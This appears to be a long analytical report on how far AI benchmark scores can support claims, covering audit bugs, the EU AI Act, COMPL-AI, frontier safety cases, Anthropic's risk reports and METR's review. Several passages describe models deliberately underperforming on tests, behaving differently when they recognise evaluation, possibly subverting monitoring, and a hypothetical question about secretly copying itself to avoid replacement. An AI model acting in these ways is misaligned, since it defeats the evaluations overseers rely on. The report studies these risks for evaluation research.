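Auditors who check whether a benchmark is valid can also get it wrong. One common check is to edit the questions. Changing the layout should leave a model's answers alone, while changing the meaning should alter them if the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, applied this check to five safety benchmarks with two small models and recorded the errors in their own procedure. They summarised each result as a ratio:

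ratio = average change after edits to the meaning / largest average change after edits to the wording or layout

A bug can produce a ratio well above 1, which would seem to favor the benchmark. The ratio divides the average score change from edits to the meaning by the average score change from edits to the layout. The denominator is kept at 0.01 or higher to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose that edits to the meaning change the scores by 0.10 on average and edits to the layout change them by 0.08. The ratio is 1.25, which is unimpressive. If a bug stops the layout edits from reaching the model, the denominator falls to 0.01 and the ratio becomes 10.

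One type of layout edit never reached the final scoring program on two of the benchmarks, so every "edited" question was identical to the original. An earlier check missed this because it covered a different part of the software, where nearly all the edits appeared to work. In another case, the program that extracted a model's answers could read only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong. Li and colleagues introduced a third error while repairing the first.

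A reader of the final numbers would not have seen any of this. The ratio can also be misleading when there is no bug. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias, so a fair model should give the same answer when an edit changes the social group in a question. A low ratio on BBQ could mean that the benchmark is poor or that the model is fair.

Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit, including comparing the edited text with what the model received. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The result therefore isn't evidence against the benchmarks. The study covers one team's software, so it shows that these errors happen but not how often. This gives auditors a reason to ask for the individual questions and answers as well as the summary.

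### The case for trusting rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He argues that a benchmark can rank systems reliably even though its scores are often a poor guide to how well those systems will do elsewhere.

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition software. Critics suspected that so many attempts on the same photographs had made the results meaningless. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the same method and tested the old systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems' ranking barely changed. Hardt and Salaudeen later built ImageNot, a set of images designed to differ from ImageNet. When they trained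 the main types of system on it from scratch, the ranking was again the same.

A flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly, because many flaws affect every model equally. If 82 of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified are impossible, every model fails those 82, and the model that solves the most of the remaining 418 still ranks first. Contamination is more damaging to rankings because one developer may have trained on the answers while another did not.

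Hardt and colleagues propose correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. When they did this, model rankings became much more consistent across benchmarks. But outsiders usually can't do this extra training on the leading commercial models, and the method measures how well a model could perform after the training rather than how the product performs today.

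The coding evidence partly supports this defence. Among the four Anthropic models that METR tested, the later ones generally did better with both the automatic grader and the maintainers. GPT-5 fits this pattern less well, because it scored near the top with the grader but wrote code of noticeably lower quality than Anthropic's models. In Epoch's October study, the two models that led on its index also led on its employees' tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch can combine so many benchmarks into one scale.

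A ranking is enough for a company that has decided to buy a coding model and wants to know which to try first. It doesn't show whether the top model is good enough to merge code without review, because the best of six models may still fail every task. To decide that, the company needs to know the acceptance rate for the model's patches on the company's own code, and it needs a limit, set beforehand, on how many bad patches it can tolerate.

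## The EU AI Act: legal requirements translated into benchmark scores

The EU AI Act sets requirements that high-risk AI systems sold in the European Union will have to meet. High-risk systems include AI for listed uses in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it.

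### What would show that a system meets Article 15

If a company sells software that uses a language model to rank job applications, the claim that the software has "an appropriate level of accuracy" is too vague to check. The company first has to define a correct ranking and measure how often the software produces one on applications like those its customers receive. It then has to justify a minimum accuracy, which under Article 8 depends partly on the system's intended purpose. Intended purpose plays much the same role here as Khlaaf's operating conditions. An accuracy of 90% might be enough for sending applications to the right department, where a person would notice mistakes, but not for rejecting applicants automatically.

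Article 13 helps an auditor here because it requires the company to state the system's accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. A seller of high-risk AI therefore can't avoid making a claim about accuracy, as the companies in *Gender Shades* could. An auditor can test whether the stated figure is true, but that doesn't establish that it is high enough, since a company could honestly report an accuracy of 60% and still break Article 15.

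### Who checks, and against what

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (normally its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, Article 43 lets providers do this themselves. The provider checks its own procedures and technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Authorities can inspect the system later, but no independent party has to examine the evidence before the sale, so this isn't an audit in Khlaaf's sense.

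Some systems need an outside check by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Providers of biometric systems can skip this check only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act and, if so, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A provider can choose not to follow the standard, but then has to show by other means that it meets those requirements.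 In Cen and Alur's terms, following the standard changes the starting presumption, so an authority that doubts the software's robustness has to produce evidence that the software isn't robust.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them by August 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. The standards were late, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

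The EU then postponed the requirements, and its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason. The obligations for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a quality management standard, the first standard written to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it gained harmonised status on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a company in any sector organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that the company's software ranks applications accurately. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the risk management standard as a draft.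 The draft standard on cybersecurity, one of the three qualities in Article 15, went out for public comment only in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

### COMPL-AI: from a legal phrase to a score

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues tried to make the Act measurable in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), before any of these standards existed. They worked at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They derived technical requirements for language models from six ethical principles in the Act and chose benchmarks for each requirement. They stressed that the result was unofficial and had no legal force.

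The table follows the robustness requirement in Article 15 from the law to a score.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Article 15 requires a robust system; COMPL-AI tests the language model alone | A robust model makes a robust system |
| It places the duty under "technical robustness and safety" and calls it "robustness and predictability" | Researchers and legislators mean the same thing by "robust" |
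| It picks benchmarks, such as exam questions with added spelling errors | Steady answers to exam questions mean steady rankings of job applications |
| It converts each result to a score from 0 to 1 and takes the average | All the benchmarks matter equally, and a good result can make up for a bad one |
| A user compares the average with the law | Somebody has set a pass mark |

The first assumption conflicts with the Act, which lets providers achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", meaning backups. Recruitment software could run two erratic models on every application and send any disagreement to a person. The system might then be robust even though neither model is. And a very steady model could be part of a product that fails whenever an applicant uploads a scanned CV.

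The meaning of "robust" causes a similar problem. Article 15 covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies", which include a failed server as well as a misspelled word. COMPL-AI's benchmarks test only how the model responds to text. One set rewords questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or adds dialect and typing mistakes. Two others alter a passage or a film review slightly, in ways that should change the answer. The last two check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another and whether it contradicts itself.

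These are sensible tests of a language model, and an erratic result would be a good reason to investigate further. Evidence for the third assumption would have to come from the recruitment software itself. For example, an auditor could add the same spelling errors to real applications and compare how much the rankings change with how much the exam answers change.

Averaging benchmark scores is a questionable way to assess a legal requirement. Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 0.71 on robustness and 0.41 on resisting attacks, which COMPL-AI averaged to 0.56 for "technical robustness and safety". But Article 15 requires both robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider can't make up for weak security with strong robustness.

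### What the 2024 scores showed

Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them all. Robustness scores ranged from 0.53 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, and small models generally did worse. All 12 scored at least 0.96 on avoiding toxic content, but none scored above 0.63 on fairness, which included tests of whether a model's guesses about people's income depended on their sex. Qwen1.5-72B had one of the better general capability scores among the openly available models (0.71) and the worst fairness score (0.37). A buyer who looked only at the usual capability benchmarks would have missed its low fairness score.

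Some scores provided almost no information. Every model got a perfect 1 for protecting personal data, because the test couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers didn't know what most of the models had trained on, so they had to guess which personal details to look for. They found no adequate way to measure explainability.

The overall score also depends on how the results are grouped. GPT-4 Turbo gets 0.84 when the five principles with scores count equally, and 0.81 when the technical requirements count equally. Yi-34B scores higher than Mixtral-8x7B on the first method (0.75 to 0.74) and lower on the second (0.68 to 0.69). The gaps are tiny, but a regulator that ranked models or set a pass mark would have to defend its choice of weights.

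Guldimann and colleagues said they could not turn the scores into verdicts on compliance until official standards existed. They did conclude, without needing the benchmarks, that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about training and data.

INSAIT's later publicity was less careful, announcing that COMPL-AI had found "EU AI regulatory flaws" in smaller models derived from DeepSeek's. These models did well on toxic content but poorly on cybersecurity and bias. Low scores are a reason to look closer, but they don't establish a breach of the law without a pass mark or a particular use to judge them against.

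The project has since replaced many of its benchmarks with harder ones. According to *COMPL-AI*, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's page for the current software, scores from the old and new versions aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. The new version sometimes grades a model's full written answer where the old one used the probabilities the model gave to each option. The page also still lists SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. Any standard that set a pass mark would therefore have to specify the test version and who updates it.

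### What the code of practice asks for

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", generally the most capable ones. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet them, but following it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

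The code's safety and security chapter lists benchmarks as one possible evaluation method, alongside methods such as adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and testers must make a serious effort to bring out a model's full abilities.

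Developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while few organisations can do this testing, but it makes independent testing least certain for the risks that are hardest to test.

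The developer defines levels of risk in measurable terms and justifies which ones it considers acceptable. So the code is mostly claim-based. The developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and uses benchmark results as part of its evidence.

### How much of the code the usual benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that evidence popular benchmarks could provide. They took 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do) from the code. They then collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ (a bias test) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions).

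An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities the question tested. To check the labels, experts independently labelled 597 of the questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
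| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

No questions covered colluding or coming into conflict with other AI systems either. Prandi and colleagues concluded that public benchmarks alone can't provide enough evidence for the risk assessment the code requires.

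Even hallucination, the best-covered category, is covered less well than it appears. MMLU supplied more than 80% of the hallucination questions, because the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a possible hallucination. But a wrong answer may only show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

The paper's figure of 88.2% coverage for "harmful manipulation", one of the four main risks in the code, has a similar weakness. It is the sum of the labels for hallucination, bias and several other categories, and can include the same question more than once. The 642 questions that directly concern manipulation make up 0.3% of the total. By that measure, manipulation is covered about as badly as cyberattacks, for which the paper gives 0.8%.

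The choice of benchmarks probably explains some of the low numbers. The paper's own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a set of biology questions, but the six benchmarks didn't include it. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, which they considered largely unrelated to safety, although writing code is a large part of AI research. They acknowledge that developers commission more specialised tests, often confidential, from organisations such as METR. The zeros therefore apply only to these six benchmarks, and other tests may fill some of the gaps.

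Errors by the AI labeller are a less likely explanation. It reproduced 76% of the experts' capability labels, so it would probably have flagged at least one question about evading oversight if the benchmarks contained dozens. That isn't certain, because the sample of 597 questions used to check it may have included none on this topic. But the result is also what one would expect from written exams, because a tester can only find out whether a model evades oversight by giving it a task and someone to evade.

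### The Commission's own researchers on benchmarks

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, have warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks, though their views are not the Commission's official position. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 and groups the problems into nine kinds, including poorly documented data, leaked test questions, tests that don't measure what their names suggest, and companies that game the results. It cites a finding that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other areas of research, which makes their limits harder to know.

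A regulator can't use the review to estimate how common these faults are, because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately looked for papers that criticise benchmarks. They started from one well-known critique and followed its citations, and they generally left out papers that introduce new benchmarks. The review is best used as a list of what to check before relying on a test.

Sandbagging, in which a developer makes a model do worse on a test than it could, is a particular problem for the Act. For Article 15, a company wants a high score, so a regulator would watch for inflated results. But the Act also uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and there a low score could spare a developer extra duties. The regulator then has to watch for deliberately lowered scores as well, sometimes from the same company.

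### Equal treatment and the limits of a proxy

Without common measures, companies could interpret Article 15 differently. One seller of recruitment software might test how its product handles spelling errors and another how its product handles server failures, and both could declare their products robust. Since most of them will assess themselves, each could choose the test it expects to pass. Authorities in 27 countries might also disagree about what is "appropriate". A shared benchmark would reduce these differences, and small companies could run a free suite like COMPL-AI instead of paying for their own study.

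A score measures only a stand-in for the legal requirement. Zhao quotes a NIST draft as saying that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". A company could improve its score on misspelled exam questions without making its rankings of applicants any steadier.

The standards could avoid much of this by specifying a procedure instead of a set of questions. For recruitment software, the provider might take 1,000 real applications, add spelling errors by a prescribed method, and report how often the shortlisting decision changes. If it changed for 30 of them, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%. If the limit were 5%, this result would support the claim that the software copes with spelling errors. Every provider would run the same test, but on the kind of text its product handles. The limit could be stricter for software that rejects people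 automatically. This would take more work than running a ready-made benchmark, and somebody would still have to check that the provider hadn't picked unusually easy applications.

Whichever kind of test the standards use, the legal presumption makes a mistake more serious. Today a good score on a robustness benchmark is only evidence, and a provider has to explain why it bears on Article 15. If a harmonised standard included the same benchmark with a pass mark, a provider that followed the standard would no longer have to explain this, however weak the link between the test and the real product. The Commission's review before it cites a standard in the Official Journal is therefore the best time to ask for evidence that systems that pass the test also work reliably in use.

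## Frontier models: test scores as evidence that a model is not dangerous

Developers of frontier models often rely on low test scores, whereas a high score counts in favour of recruitment software. They want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help an amateur attack a power grid. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. They are used in inability arguments, which are arguments that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it had no safeguards.

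### From a top claim to a test result

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute use the Claims, Arguments, and Evidence framework to set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The table follows one branch of their template from top to bottom.

| Level | What the developer claims | Warrant for the step up |
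|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | |
| Risk model | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer tested the easiest routes to serious harm, and a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones |
| Proxy tasks | With the model's help, a non-expert would score below the apprentice level on two sets of hacking challenges | The challenges predict success against real infrastructure, and the pass marks match what real people can do |
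| Evaluation result | The model scored below that level when tested | The test setups cover the ways attackers would use the model, and the testers brought out its full ability |

The hacking challenges are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. A program can grade them, because the player either finds the string or doesn't.

Starting with the easiest attacks saves work, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. If a model failed at a beginner's step but managed an expert's, tests of the easy attacks would miss the danger. Goemans and colleagues want outside experts to check the choice of risk models, and they suggest involving governments because some attack methods are secret.

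To set a pass mark for the proxy tasks, the developer has to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. Experiments with volunteers can supply these baselines, though volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to pick tasks the model fails, so somebody else should review the selection.

For the last step, testers have to decide who or what does the hacking. A novice who asks a chatbot for advice may accomplish less with a model than a program that lets the same model run tools by itself, so a failure in one setup is weak evidence that the other would fail.

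The template has a separate branch for new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. For these, the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. That plan fails if anyone can download the model's weights, and a company that can withdraw its model would lose money by doing so.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities. If an argument depended on four warrants, each with an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. If one failed, the developer would no longer have shown that the model is harmless, though it might still be.

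### What 50 failures can show

Suppose a model solves none of 50 hacking tasks. The calculation for Pieces' error rate gives an upper limit on its true success rate *p*:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.058

If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds at most 5.8% of the time. But attackers can try again. At a success rate of 5.8%, the chance of at least one success is 45% in ten independent tries and 95% in 50, so the test can't rule out a model that would very likely succeed within 50 attempts. If the model failed all of 500 tasks, the limit would fall to 0.6%, but 50 tries at that rate would still have a 26% chance of at least one success.

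These figures describe the worst case the results allow, and the true rate may be zero. They also depend on how the successes are spread. An average of 5.8% could mean the model solves any task about once in 17 tries, or that it always solves one task in 17 and never the rest. In the second case, retrying after a failure doesn't help, and the attacker has to look for an easier target.

The 5.8% limit also assumes that:

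- the tasks represent real attacks
- the testers made a full effort to draw out the model's ability
- the model behaves the same way in tests as in use

Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help if one of these assumptions is false.

A model's score can depend enormously on how much effort testers make. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives several examples. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta was wrong to think its tests showed that. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because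 someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

If the testers' setup succeeds only half as often as a determined attacker would, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate after 50 failed attempts is 11.6% instead of 5.8%. Testers rarely know that fraction, so they usually can't correct for it.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. It might act more cautiously, or it might do worse on purpose, which would directly undermine an inability argument. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that then-current models were very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately. As a check, they proposed training the model further on examples of successful solutions, since a model that was hiding an ability should then improve suddenly. They warned that this check can fail, for instance if the examples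 don't suit the model.

By February 2026, Anthropic's risk assessments were reporting on whether its models recognised tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said unusually often that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic found that some models it had trained to refuse fewer requests said this less often. A lower count may not mean that a model recognises fewer tests, because it leaves out any the model recognises without saying so. Anthropic also warned that more capable models may be better at subverting its tests and monitoring.

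Tests can differ from use even if a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give an example in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. A short question tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email that mentions the replacement in passing, and it would have tools to act with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answer to the question is poor evidence of what the agent would do, though they call their evidence preliminary. Their argument concerns what models tend to do, but the equivalent step for measuring abilities is to test a model with the tools and information it would have in use.

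### A biology test that models began to pass

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections. It had designed these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 could do this, although it had not found that it could.

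In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence for such decisions at eight companies. They found that four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for this risk. Among the others, fixed sets of questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

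Models had overtaken human experts on most of the public question sets, but the sets differ in what they measure. One consists of published laboratory protocols into which its makers have inserted errors for the model to spot. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so a high score is weak evidence of danger. Ho and Berg give more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing problems in practical laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

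None of these tests requires anyone to handle a sample. Sceptics argue that would-be attackers lack practical skills and well-equipped laboratories, which a chatbot can't supply. Ho and Berg accept that the tests mostly leave these obstacles out, but they don't find the objection decisive, because virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other difficulties and many people already have access to laboratories.

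A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score does not settle whether it is dangerous. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations provide no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections. These conclusions are consistent if the developer has to prove that its model lacks this ability. It was no longer clear whether Anthropic's model lacked it, and Anthropic treated that uncertainty as a failure to prove that the model was incapable.

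An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model, could provide more direct evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also calls for more realistic tests with clear controls. But volunteers in a university laboratory have equipment that an attacker might not, which could make the model look more useful than it is, and a study that lasts a few weeks could miss what a motivated group would achieve in a year.

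SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends question-based tests as a tier of evidence below uplift studies. SecureBio developed the virology test, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Such tests are much cheaper than laboratory trials, so a company can run them on every model and reserve the trials for models that pass the tests.

### Scores without a decision rule

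AI Lab Watch argued that companies mostly failed to explain how their scores led to their conclusions. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests the company reported, but OpenAI didn't explain why it thought o3 was still below that threshold, or what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores for comparison.

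Anthropic did publish thresholds, but AI Lab Watch called at least two of them absurd. One was for a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times that score. Ho and Berg noticed that this would be 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the scale, but if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was.

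An outsider couldn't audit most of the claims the companies made, because the reports gave no decision rule for which results would contradict them. The claims could still be true. AI Lab Watch, for example, accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest safety.

Later in 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked company reports against 23 reporting criteria. At least one report met 16 of the criteria at least partly, so companies can publish most of this information. Reporting on individual evaluations was much less complete. OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another.

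No company seems to have replied in the discussion under *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. One commenter partly defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, so even an impressive score may mean little in practice. That argument would justify a high threshold, but not one above the maximum score.

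The companies' own documents contain partial answers. Anthropic wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. It also warned that its scores on an AI research test weren't directly comparable with METR's, after METR measured 0.51 for a model that had scored 0.21 in Anthropic's own test. Secrecy about biology tests can also be legitimate, since the details might help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all the gaps, because a company could publish the range of possible scores without helping anyone build a weapon.

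### When the claim moves to the safeguards

Once a model does well on tests of dangerous capabilities, its developer can't argue that it is incapable of harm and needs a different claim, usually that safeguards would stop people from misusing it. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic acknowledged the model's high level of knowledge in both fields, but cited real-time conversation filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, vetting of customers exempt from them, and measures against theft of the model.

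A better biology benchmark wouldn't help check this claim. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for some contractors' conversations for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

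Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It has corrected the February report. The filters may have worked perfectly in every test during those eleven months. An auditor could have found the gap only by comparing a complete record of conversations with a record of those the filters had checked, much as the auditor of the email agent compared deliveries with permissions.

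### METR's audit of an argument

The same February report contains an inability argument that METR reviewed externally. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). It feared that automated research could shift the balance of power between countries or speed up AI beyond anyone's control. Its main sub-claim was that the model couldn't yet fully automate research in key fields, and Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields.

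The test scores gave this sub-claim little support. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and had nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tests. For a second internal set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, but the score doesn't show that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher.

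Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. The company reported that no participant thought it could. Participants said the model couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks by itself, though they estimated that it increased their productivity by a median of 100%.

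METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. The first (METR, 2026) assessed the report as Anthropic had written it. The second, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The table gives its verdicts on the main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
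|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, or come very close | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

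METR accepted the conclusion but not Anthropic's evidence for it. On the central survey question, the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would all have ticked that box, and the result would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had since become more pessimistic about the model. METR objected that people may feel pressure to give the reassuring answer in a direct conversation, especially when nobody questions those who gave that answer at first. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was 15 employees below 50% and one missing answer. The survey's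 introduction also described it as a main input for "ruling out or in" the higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also disputed the step from the sub-claim to the top claim. If AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. This objection concerns the warrant, so even a perfect survey wouldn't have answered it.

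METR lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research gives early warning for biology or cybersecurity. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep other evidence private.

Evidence from outside the report led METR to agree that the risk was very low. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. A company deciding whether to release a new model has no such record of public use, and METR noted that neither the report nor its own review covered Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

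The terms of the review were better than in many commercial audits. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free access to their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, a right METR wants to end in future. The company removed nothing from this review, but readers can't tell from one published review whether a harsher one would have been published. METR had also reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and it saw an unredacted version for its March 2026 review.

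### After the tests stop registering progress

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, covered "Model 2", a system the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". OpenAI was meanwhile slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. In both cases, the lack of a convincing inability argument counted against the model.

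Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust that can request an outside review of the August report had not done so. A review would have been more useful than one in February, because the evidence now depended more on the company's judgement.

Developers can also collect examples of failure. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 includes cases where the model did worse than human researchers, for example by inventing something or ignoring a correction. These cases contradict a claim that the model is a reliable researcher. They are weaker evidence that it can't do dangerous research, because a model that fails often may still succeed sometimes, and an attacker may need only one success.

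### Testing the safety benchmarks

A developer that relies on safeguards has to show that its model refuses harmful requests, and it often cites safety benchmarks as evidence. In an early critique, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, so a developer could report progress on safety after only making its model more capable.

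Safety benchmarks also have limited coverage. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks their makers already knew. About 79% relied on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

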